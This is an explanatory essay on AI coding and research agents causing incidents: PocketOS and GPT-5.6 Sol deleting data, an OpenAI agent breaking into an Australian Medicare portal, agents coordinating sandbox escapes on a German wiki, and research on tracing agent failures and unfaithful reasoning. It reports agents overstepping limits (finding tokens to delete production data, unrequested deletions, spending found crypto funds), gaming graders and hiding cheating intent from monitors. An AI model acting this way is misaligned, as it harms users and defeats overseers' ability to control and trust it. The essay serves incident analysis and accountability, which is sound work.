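Nine months after the Replit deletion, a similar deletion happened at PocketOS, which already kept a separate staging environment. The AI Incident Database dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the company kept its data with the hosting provider Railway.

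The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage that works like a disk. To get access, it searched local files and found an API token, a string of characters that identifies a program to a service. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway accepted it for other operations too, including deletion. Railway did not require confirmation. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how a single request removed the production database and all volume-level backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

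Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway helped recover the data and introduced a delay before deletions take effect. The delay is a simple and effective safeguard because an owner who notices a mistaken deletion in time can cancel it, whatever the agent was trying to do.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* urges caution about the details, because some come from the agent itself. Railway's logs could confirm the deletion request, and the token's settings would show what the token allowed. The agent's statement that it had guessed instead of verifying is a self-report, like the Replit agent's account of its "panic". Crane's headline calls the statement a written confession, which gives it more weight than it deserves.

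Crane blames Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an AI industry that markets safety faster than it delivers it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the decision to give an agent access to production. Crane says nobody made that decision knowingly, because PocketOS had not realised what the token could do. But the company had left the token in a file that the agent could read. Each of the three companies could have prevented the loss alone. PocketOS could have stored the token elsewhere and kept a recent backup with another provider, Cursor could have blocked the destructive request, and Railway could have issued tokens that work for only one purpose.

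The deletion also shows a limit to Replit's main remedy. Separate environments offer little protection if the agent can reach a credential for the live one, or if the same credential can delete the backups. Before letting an agent work, a team can test for this by having an engineer try every available credential, from the agent's own environment, on a dummy volume in production. Each attempt should fail. This test is much stronger than watching the agent behave well, because a correctly configured access control produces the same result every time, while a model's behavior varies.

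### GPT-5.6 Sol and the home directory

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models generally available. The largest, Sol, runs in Codex, the company's coding agent. The next day, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the AI investor and founder Matt Shumer reported that Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents and settings. Three days later the developer Bruno Lemos wrote that Sol had deleted a production database. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, describes a third case and says one of the developers reported that the damage began after the agent had finished the task.

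Shumer was using Codex's high-autonomy Ultra mode when a sub-agent deleted files from his home directory during a cleanup. The main agent had started the sub-agent to review work. The sub-agent ran `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and all its contents without asking, on the home directory. Shumer stopped it only after it had done much of the damage.

Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, on the most common cause. On Mac and Linux computers, the variable `$HOME` holds the location of the user's home directory. The model tried to point `$HOME` to a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the real home directory. A command meant to remove temporary files can delete the home directory instead if the new value never takes effect, or if the command runs in a fresh session where `$HOME` has its old value again.

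Sottiaux said that this happened most often when users had enabled full access mode and were running Codex without a sandbox or automatic review. He called it an "honest mistake" by the model. That explanation fits Shumer's report well, but it fits less well when an agent starts a cleanup nobody requested, because starting the cleanup was itself the first error.

### What OpenAI had disclosed

OpenAI had warned of related behaviour two weeks before the general release. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, reported that the models went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 had, though still rarely. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what risks it found.

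Part of the evidence came from simulated use inside OpenAI, in which researchers had both Sol and GPT-5.5 continue real coding sessions from their opening parts. A separate model imitated the responses of the files and tools, so no real system was at risk, and an automated monitor rated each continuation for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff.

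The card also describes an actual case in which a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers that exist as software on a larger one), which OpenAI numbers 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped active processes and removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone. OpenAI attributed such behaviour to overeagerness and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden was allowed. System prompts that stressed persistence could make it worse.

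OpenAI had also tested for accidental data loss. In one evaluation, a model had to finish a task without overwriting a user's changes in the same workspace. OpenAI had released earlier models with extra cautionary prompts, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to take care without them. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 when measured only on avoiding overwrites. The evaluation covers edits to protected work within a project, so a model could do well on it and still delete a home directory by mishandling a variable.

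OpenAI had disclosed the general risk, but not the specific fault that Sottiaux later described. The two problems call for different precautions. In the virtual machine case, Sol detected that the names did not match and went ahead anyway. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has a fair chance of catching that, and OpenAI found that Sol's descriptions of planned deletions were more explicit than its predecessor's. In the `$HOME` case, the reasoning might contain only a harmless-looking plan to remove a temporary folder.

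The disclosure was also easy to miss. The card's introduction lists the most important findings, the first of which includes the tendency to take unrequested actions. But the deleted data and the virtual machines appear much later, in a technical section on alignment, where OpenAI advises users to supervise the agent's work, particularly on long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the general release on 9 July, repeats the warning and the advice.

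Supervision is a weak protection against a command that finishes in seconds. Shumer stepped in and still lost most of his files. At PocketOS, a person would have had nine seconds to notice the request, understand it and find a way to stop it.

### OpenAI's response and later deletions

Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI did not want such deletions to happen even to people working without the sandbox or automatic review, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. He promised a detailed post-mortem, a change to the instructions that Codex gives the model, further safeguards in the surrounding software, and efforts to guide more users towards safer permission modes. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that OpenAI has since told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`,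 strengthened its checks on risky deletion commands and added safety training. The instruction about system variables restores some of the written caution that OpenAI had tried to do without.

By July, users had a safer option. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex users once had to choose between a default mode with frequent approval requests and a full access mode with little oversight. In late April OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a separate agent approves or denies any action that would cross the sandbox boundary. Someone who knew about Auto-review and still chose full access bears some responsibility for the result. But OpenAI had offered full access as a normal setting, and a user could reasonably take the name to mean that the agent may open any file, without expecting it to delete them all.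 OpenAI also knew from its own tests that Sol was more likely than its predecessor to do serious damage.

Sottiaux said such deletions happened "extremely rarely", based on a handful of reports. That may be true, but people who lose a few files may never report it. Even a rare fault can harm many people if a product is popular. If one session in 100,000 ended in a serious deletion, a million sessions a day would produce about ten serious deletions a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing such a fault at least once before release, OpenAI would need to run about 300,000 realistic test sessions, which would have to include the unprotected settings that some users choose.

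Similar reports concern other models. In the OpenAI user forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one person described losing 700 GB after asking GPT-5.4 to clear unnecessary files from a project folder. A GPT-6 Sol user complained of more than $10,000 in costs after asking it to reboot a server (lasertiger, in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*). TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an alleged deletion by Anthropic's Claude Code, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes another that also involved a mix-up of variables.

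These are mostly single users' accounts. They don't show which model is the most dangerous, but they make it unlikely that the problem lay in GPT-5.6 alone. Several of the losses extended beyond the folder the agent was supposed to work in, and a sandbox limiting it to that folder would have prevented the damage outside it. A sandbox would not have saved Lemkin's database, which was part of the project the agent was meant to build.

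## Experiments on explaining an agent's failure from its records

After most of these deletions, outsiders had little evidence except screenshots, company statements and the agent's own account. A complete trace could have settled some of the disputes, such as whether an Amazon engineer approved Kiro's deletion, but not all of them, because a trace lists what happened without marking the step that caused the failure. Researchers have tested how often people and AI models can find that step, and whether the reasons an agent writes down are its real ones.

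### The records an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes of an incident into three classes and ask which records would reveal each. They adapted the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's mistake to the airline's practices.

System factors are the same wherever the agent works. They include its training data and methods, its system prompt, and its scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model and its tools. Contextual factors belong to a particular run, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled its inputs. It may overlook or misunderstand an input, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use this class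 to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as people do.

One failure can have causes in all three classes. When the refund agent sent $90 to the wrong person, the builder's scaffolding may have supplied an old copy of the policy, the payment tool may have accepted payments without a successful identity check, and the agent may have misread "no match". Each cause needs a different repair, possibly by a different company. The invented entries below show what a trace of that payment might contain.

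| Field | Entry for the $90 payment | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Version of 3 March; temperature (randomness of outputs) 0.7 | Had an update changed the agent, and can anyone rerun it? |
| Prompt | Instructions, version 41: refund only a verified account holder. Customer's message: asks for $90 back | Had the shop forbidden this payment? |
| Retrieved text | Refund policy, copy dated 9 January | Did the agent have the current policy? |
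| First tool call and result | Identity check on name and email: "no match" | What information did the agent have when it paid? |
| Second tool call and result | $90 to a card ending 4417: accepted at 14:02 | What did the agent do, and did it work? |
| Permission | Payments up to $100; no passed identity check required | Why did the payment system let it through? |
| Approver | Nobody for this payment; the head of payments set the $100 limit | Which person made a decision, and what was it? |

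An investigator could establish from these entries that the shop had forbidden the payment, that the agent had received a failed identity check, and that the payment system released the money anyway.

The last two rows matter most when companies argue about who was at fault. Ezell and colleagues want a record of how the agent gained access to each tool, but their table of useful records has no separate entry for a human approver. A company should add one, and should record the permissions in force at the time of the incident, because an engineer may tighten them within an hour.

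### What companies report, keep and delete

Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include the exact model and system versions, settings such as the temperature, a description of each tool and what it let the agent do, and a log without the sensitive parts. Companies would keep other records for investigators who ask for them, including the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, a log of changes to each version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. After a severe incident, investigators might also need secure access to the model itself to reconstruct what happened.

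Removing personal details from an agent's records can also remove the explanation for its failure. For example, an identity check might fail because a customer registered as "Ann-Marie" and later typed "Annmarie". A log that blanks out names would hide the mismatch. A log that replaces each name with a code would show that the names differed, but not how.

If retention periods are short, a provider may have deleted all its records of a failure before anyone investigates. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some business customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If the rightful owner of the refund complains on day 40, the provider's copy may be gone. The shop can keep its own record of what it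 sent and received, but it can't recreate the provider's internal logs.

Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that companies extend when an investigation begins, and longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from users' accounts. Longer storage leaves more customer messages for an intruder to steal. A shop could reduce that risk by keeping the versions, permissions, tool calls and approvals for years and deleting the conversations sooner, but it would then lose the evidence of what the customer asked for.

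EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data without the user clicking on anything. Ezell and colleagues had public information but no trace of the agent's run. They could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Better filtering might prevent both failures, but a developer would need to know which one had occurred before changing the model's training.

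### The first benchmark

Someone still has to read the trace, which may run to hundreds of steps. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a language model can do this. It contains 184 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together, with an average of 22 steps. People designed some of the systems by hand and an algorithm assembled the others. For each run, the benchmark names the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed:

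t* = min {t : correcting step t turns the failure into a success}

"Agent" here means one component of the system, such as the one that searches the web. Naming that component does not show which company or person is accountable.

The benchmark came with three methods. In the first, a model reads the whole trace at once. In the second, it reads one step at a time, looking for the first decisive mistake. In the third, a binary search, it decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

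*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that read the whole record at once named the right agent in 51% to 54% of runs but the exact step in only about 13%. Models found the mistake more often when they read step by step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the benchmark's original step scores as 25.5% on one part and 8.8% on the other.

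Some of that success may have been luck. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that picking steps at random was right about 16% of the time on the algorithm-built systems and 6% on the hand-built ones. Always choosing the first step also scored 16% on the algorithm-built systems. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* therefore reports how far a method beats a guess based on position alone. Without that comparison, a tool could score well by favouring early steps, where mistakes tend to occur.

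Stronger models alone have not solved the problem. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the traces to five recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and asked them directly what caused the failure. The models named the exact step in 3% to 12% of the hand-built runs and 11% to 22% of the others.

### Better results in 2026

Organising the evidence helps much more. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model first map which steps used information from which earlier steps. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces each error to its source, and checks whether later steps repeated or corrected it. Finally, it judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

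In one example, a system had to count the films that appeared on two rankings. At step 12, a web agent fetched a table that contained the needed entry, *Demon Slayer*. At step 16, another agent left that film out of its comparison, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The links between the steps show that the search worked and the mistake came at step 16, which the benchmark also lists as the mistake. Someone who saw only the final answer might have blamed the search.

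Using GLM-5.2, this method identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 52.7%. The same model found only 17.9% of the steps when it read each whole trace at once, so most of the gain came from the method. The 95% confidence interval for the 52.7% figure, based on 184 runs, is about 45% to 60%.

Jin and colleagues feed the trace to an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and train a small program to recognise decisive steps from the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. The program found 45.4% of the decisive steps in the algorithm-built runs and 33.3% in the hand-built ones. The method does not reveal what went on inside the failed agent, because those internal numbers come from the model reading the trace, which may not be the model that made the mistake.

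A shortlist is easier to get right than a single answer. On one set of runs, the program's top-ranked step was correct 36% of the time, but its top five included the right step 78% of the time, and an engineer can check five steps. Diagnoses can also be useful when many are wrong. When Deng and colleagues used theirs in a system that writes guidance for agents, the agents' accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual diagnoses. But a shop that wants to charge its supplier for a wrong refund needs the right answer for that refund, and a method that is wrong about the step nearly half the time isn't reliable enough for that.

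### Planted errors, long runs and missing inputs

The scores depend heavily on the kind of failure. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying part of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error at a known point. Jin and colleagues' program found 91.4% of these errors after training on other examples from the same benchmark. However, the runs average only 7.5 steps, and random guessing finds about a quarter of the errors. A planted error may also be easier to find than one an agent makes in ordinary work.

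*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures that arose naturally in tasks such as travel planning and software repair. The runs average 156 steps, and in more than a quarter of them the agents continued for over 100 steps after the original mistake. The best method found the exact step of that mistake in 24.1% of runs. It identified the responsible role in 51.1%, compared with 40.3% for a rule that always picks the role most often responsible in each type of task.

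| Benchmark | Failed runs | Average steps | Errors | A leading exact-step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 22 | Natural | 52.7%, DeFA |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | 7.5 | Planted | 91.4%, ReCast, after training on similar cases |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156 | Natural | 24.1%, RCTA |

People also struggle to locate failures in the long runs. When two annotators independently examined the same failure, they chose the same role in 66.1% of pairs and the same step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements, so a tool could in principle score above 40% on identifying the step, but one annotator's confident answer is weak evidence of where a failure began.

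Some disagreements with the official answer make little practical difference. In one run, an agent treated nightly hotel prices as totals for a two-night stay in every step from 73 to 77. The official answer is step 73, although the price in the final itinerary came from step 74. A tool that names step 74 gets no credit for the exact step, even though it would lead a developer to the same fault.

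Other disagreements come from differing definitions of a decisive step. Suppose one component of the refund system fetches an old policy, and a second component that should check its date lets it pass. Under the Who&When definition, the first component made the decisive error, because correcting that error would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would name the checker, because the run could still have recovered until the checker let the old policy through. Both answers are reasonable, but if different companies built the two components, the choice of definition could determine which company the tool identifies as at fault.

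Investigators agree more when the question is broader. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people sorted failures on a software engineering benchmark by type of cause. Their agreement was 0.929, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An AI judge that could run code and tests reached 0.833, though the benefit of running code depended on the model. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's failures to a defective task, which would favor a company defending its agent.

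Diagnosing a failure depends on what the trace contains as well as on its length. The Who&When traces contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the cause from at least 21% of these traces. The researchers built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with full inputs, tool logs and system settings. An AI investigator that could search these records found the exact step that caused the failure in 30% of runs. Without the inputs and system information, its score fell to 17%.

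That investigator also had the correct answer to each task. Without the answers, the score fell from 30% to 26%. In a live refund, the correct answer is often unknown when the investigation begins, so a shop should expect results closer to 26%.

### Replay and counterfactual tests

Someone reading a trace can only estimate whether a correction would have prevented the failure. To test this, an investigator restores the system to its state just before a chosen step, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. This is a counterfactual test, because it shows what would have happened under a different condition. For the $90 payment, the investigator could replace the old policy with the current one. If the agent then reliably refuses to pay, the old policy was a cause.

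A single replay is weak evidence because the model's outputs are partly random. Suppose the agent gets the case right in 20% of replays with no changes. An investigator who makes ten irrelevant changes and replays each once has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of seeing at least one apparent repair. If they then follow the rule of blaming the earliest step whose correction works, they will probably pick a step that had nothing to do with the failure.

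The remedy is to replay both versions many times and compare their success rates. The sample-size formula used earlier for regressions gives about ten replays of each version to detect a correction that raises success from 20% to 80%, and about 80 of each, or 160 in all, to detect one that raises it from 20% to 40%. The investigator may have to repeat this for several steps. Setting the model's temperature to zero makes its outputs less random, but then the investigator is testing a different configuration from the one that failed.

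The environment may also have changed. The provider may have retired the model version, the customer may have closed the account, and a web page may have new text. The investigator also can't send another real $90 just to repeat the run. Recorded tool replies solve part of the problem, as long as the agent makes the same calls as before. If the corrected agent asks the customer for a second form of identification, the recording contains no reply, so someone has to write or simulate one. The result then depends partly on how realistic that reply is.

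Chen and colleagues tested how much replaying a run helps when a good trace is already available. Their AI investigator used the records to propose steps that likely caused the failure, then reran the system from those points to check them. With replay, its average step score rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or from 67 to 73 correct answers in 220 runs. This difference could be due to chance. The replays mostly changed a single step, so more thorough tests might do better. On this evidence, recording the inputs helps far more than replaying the run.

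Replay can also supply training data. *AgenTracer* describes a framework that labels failed runs by correcting steps and replaying them, and creates more failures by planting errors. A small model trained on the results located mistakes better than much larger general-purpose models. However, if the labels depend on single replays that succeeded by luck, the model will learn to repeat the labelling errors.

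Even a perfect replay may identify several causes. In the refund case, the current policy, a clearer reply than "no match", or a payment tool that required a passed check might have prevented the payment. The absence of each would be a cause, but the shop can't use replay to determine which of these causes somebody had a duty to prevent.

### Whether an agent's stated reasons are its real ones

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is a self-report, and agents' self-reports can be wrong, as Replit's agent was when it said a rollback was impossible. If the text is accurate, it might explain a failure quickly. For example, the refund agent might have written "the name differs only by a hyphen, so this is the same customer".

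Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning revealed its plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. But developers can make a model's stated reasons less faithful to its real ones. OpenAI research that Ezell and colleagues cite found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to hide the intention and cheat anyway.

Hint experiments measure one kind of mismatch between a model's written reasoning and what influenced its answer. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches from C to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Because answers also vary by chance, they have to estimate how many switches would have happened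 without the hint.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models six kinds of hint about the answer to a question. When a hint appeared to change the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The models usually argued for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

A model can follow a simple hint without working anything out in writing, so it has little need to mention the hint, and these figures therefore do not mean that 75% of everything a model writes about its reasoning is false. Later in 2025 the evaluation organisation METR repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps of work to use, and the models nearly always wrote that work down. An agent's written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to how it planned a complicated deletion than to why it accepted one doubtful identity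 check.

This advantage may not last. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, examines how AI systems may become harder to investigate after an incident. The institute has since reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

An investigator can use the same design on a live failure. They can replay the refund case with and without the old policy, and see whether the payment changes and whether the agent's reasoning mentions the policy. If the payment changes but the reasoning doesn't mention the policy, the replay is better evidence of the cause than the reasoning is. If the reasoning gives the policy as the cause but the payment stays the same without it, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

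### Explaining the model or keeping a record

Not knowing what inside the model produced an agent's action makes it harder, though perhaps not impossible, to answer properly for the agent. A company without this knowledge can't be sure that the failure won't happen again, or that its repair addressed the cause. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic, the company knew which changes it had made to the training, but it could say only that changes which had looked beneficial separately "may have played a part" when combined.

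OpenAI nevertheless withdrew the update within days, which it could do because it had a record of what it had released and a working earlier version. Similarly, in the PocketOS deletion, the deletion request, the token's settings and the missing confirmation step are enough to show how each of the three companies could have prevented the loss, whatever happened inside the model. If companies could not be held accountable until there was a full causal explanation, they would also benefit from building agents that nobody can explain, and the customer who lost $90 would have to wait for repayment.

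A reliable record of actions and permissions is therefore a better basis for deciding who must stop an agent, repair the damage and compensate people. The record must contain more than a list of outputs, as the fall from 30% to 17% in Chen and colleagues' experiment shows. It must also come from the payment system, the database and the access controls, which log what happened regardless of what the agent writes. Someone other than the party under suspicion needs access to it, or the public will be left with competing statements, as it was after Amazon's December disruption.

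A record alone may not explain a failure when an agent stays within its permissions and every step looks reasonable. Suppose the refund agent refuses genuine claims more often when the customer has a foreign-sounding name. Each trace would show a permitted decision and a plausible reason. To detect the bias, the shop would have to replay many requests with only the name changed and compare the refusal rates. Without this test, the shop could mislead a customer who has a legal right to an explanation by passing on the agent's stated reason. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require the original requests, which the shop may have deleted to protect customers' privacy.

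## An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

An investigator can study a trace only after someone notices that something went wrong. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August but did not tell the agency until 10 September, and the prime minister's office found out nine days later. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), this was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

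Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September (29 September in Australia), and from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses these documents to reconstruct who knew what, and when.

### A question about skin medicines

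OpenAI trains its models on a broad range of research questions so that they learn to find and interpret public information. According to the company's description, reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), this agent had to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It ran on an experimental OpenAI model built for internal use only, without the full safeguards of the company's public products.

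The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for Medicare figures. It got into non-public parts of the system, ran commands, and read technical information and source code. OpenAI says the agent did all this to find the spending figure.

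OpenAI built the agent, chose the task and started the run, so it was both provider and deployer. Services Australia was affected without ever having agreed to take part. OpenAI has apologised and accepts that the access should not have happened, so accountability is less disputed than it was after Amazon's December disruption. It is harder to explain why the people who needed to know found out so late.

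| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email and starts triage | 84 |
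| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw; the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber bodies have been told | 92 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes the incident public | 97 |
| 29 September | OpenAI publishes its apology | 102 |

The email arrived 83 days after the break-in, whether both are dated in American or Australian time. Some accounts say 84 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), for example, mixes the two time zones. It counts from 18 June, the American date of the break-in and the one that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email.

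### A test on someone else's server

This run acted on someone else's live system, so it needed live monitoring as much as any product does. Much of the case for training and evaluating models before release is that mistakes do no harm at that stage, which was not true here. A review before release could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release this model and the harm happened during the kind of testing that such a review depends on.

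Developers can test agents without using real systems. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would delete users' data, a second model imitated the files and tools. Web research is harder to imitate because the agent needs real pages with real figures. A developer can save copies of public pages for the agent to search, but the copies are incomplete and go out of date. A model trained only on copies will also use the live web for the first time when it works for customers.

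OpenAI has now accepted that trade-off. It says it has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). That block would have stopped this break-in whatever the model had decided to do. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents, and this case supports their view. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that weak controls were one cause and that models had also improved faster than the company expected.

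More testing would have been a poor substitute for a barrier. OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Even if only one run in a million ended in a break-in, a billion runs would produce about 1,000 break-ins. To rule out a higher rate, testers would need about three million runs without a break-in, in an environment where an agent could fail safely.

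A model that breaks into systems during training can also learn to do it again. An automated grader scores each answer, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only whether the figure is right, an agent that steals the figure scores better than one that reports it couldn't find the figure. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that OpenAI's training probably did reward successful cheating in this way, because a scoring program that doesn't detect the cheating still rewards the answer.

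OpenAI has published a similar case that partly supports him. In June, an internal model got around the access controls on a government website, which OpenAI did not name, and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The grader marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the behaviour. OpenAI has not published the grades for the Medicare run, so it is unclear whether training rewarded that break-in.

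### Why nobody raised the alarm in June

The agent could have stopped and reported that it couldn't find the figure. Once it had gone further, an automated monitor could have alerted an OpenAI engineer, but the company extended its misalignment monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs only after this and other incidents. (Reinforcement learning is training by scored trial and error. OpenAI uses "misalignment" to mean behaviour its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted.) Services Australia, whose Cyber Security Operation Centre is staffed day and night, might have spotted the unusual activity in its own logs, but it learned of the break-in from OpenAI.

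As far as the records show, nobody chose to wait during the first period. People at both organisations could have escalated a problem, but they did not know of one. They needed a better alarm, and a rule requiring quick disclosure would not have helped them.

The agents' written reasoning might have provided an alarm. In the hospital data case, the model wrote several times about whether its actions were "ethical" and then carried on. In another case, on 26 June, a GPT-5.6 Sol model found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and paid for something with it. Its reasoning included a question about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September. Written reasoning is weak evidence of why an agent acted, but it can still be used to trigger an alarm. A program can search it for words that tend to appear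 when something is going wrong, across far more runs than people could read.

Alarms that rely on a model's reasoning may be getting weaker. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. A monitor that also checks where an agent connects and what it sends would depend less on the model's written reasoning.

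### The German wiki

OpenAI may have had an earlier warning. In May and June, agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a group of researchers called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history. The agents were working on timed research tasks and used the wiki to share answers, links and ways to get out of their test environments.

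The agents' first successful post was on 24 May. A volunteer moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting the posts, and the agents set up backup pages. On 21 June, someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. The researchers concluded that OpenAI employees had probably seen the posts and shut the agents down.

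If they are right, someone at OpenAI knew within days of the Medicare break-in that agents under test were writing to outside websites. OpenAI could have searched other recent runs then, and might have found the break-in about seven weeks earlier. It began searching only after a more serious incident in July, when models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

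OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. It said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be reported in publications such as system cards. The Hugging Face breach had affected the security of both companies, so OpenAI handled it as a conventional security incident and disclosed it the next day. How OpenAI classified each incident determined how quickly it disclosed it. A research finding has no deadline, and nobody outside the company is waiting for it, but the wiki's moderator was dealing with thousands of unwanted posts while OpenAI may have known their source.

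Accounts differ on whether anyone at OpenAI tried to escalate the matter. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which addresses only part of the allegation.

### Twenty-nine days of waiting for a full account

By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had a record of the Medicare break-in. This was the first point at which somebody knew enough to warn Services Australia. (If the team noticed the break-in before that date, OpenAI detected it faster than 54 days but held on to the news for longer than 29.)

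Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI waited because it wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. The company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The reason had some merit. OpenAI was sorting through a very large number of runs and had found activity at four Australian agencies, some of which looked like ordinary use of a public website. A hurried warning can name the wrong system or leave out the most important fact. Security staff who receive many vague warnings may also start to ignore them.

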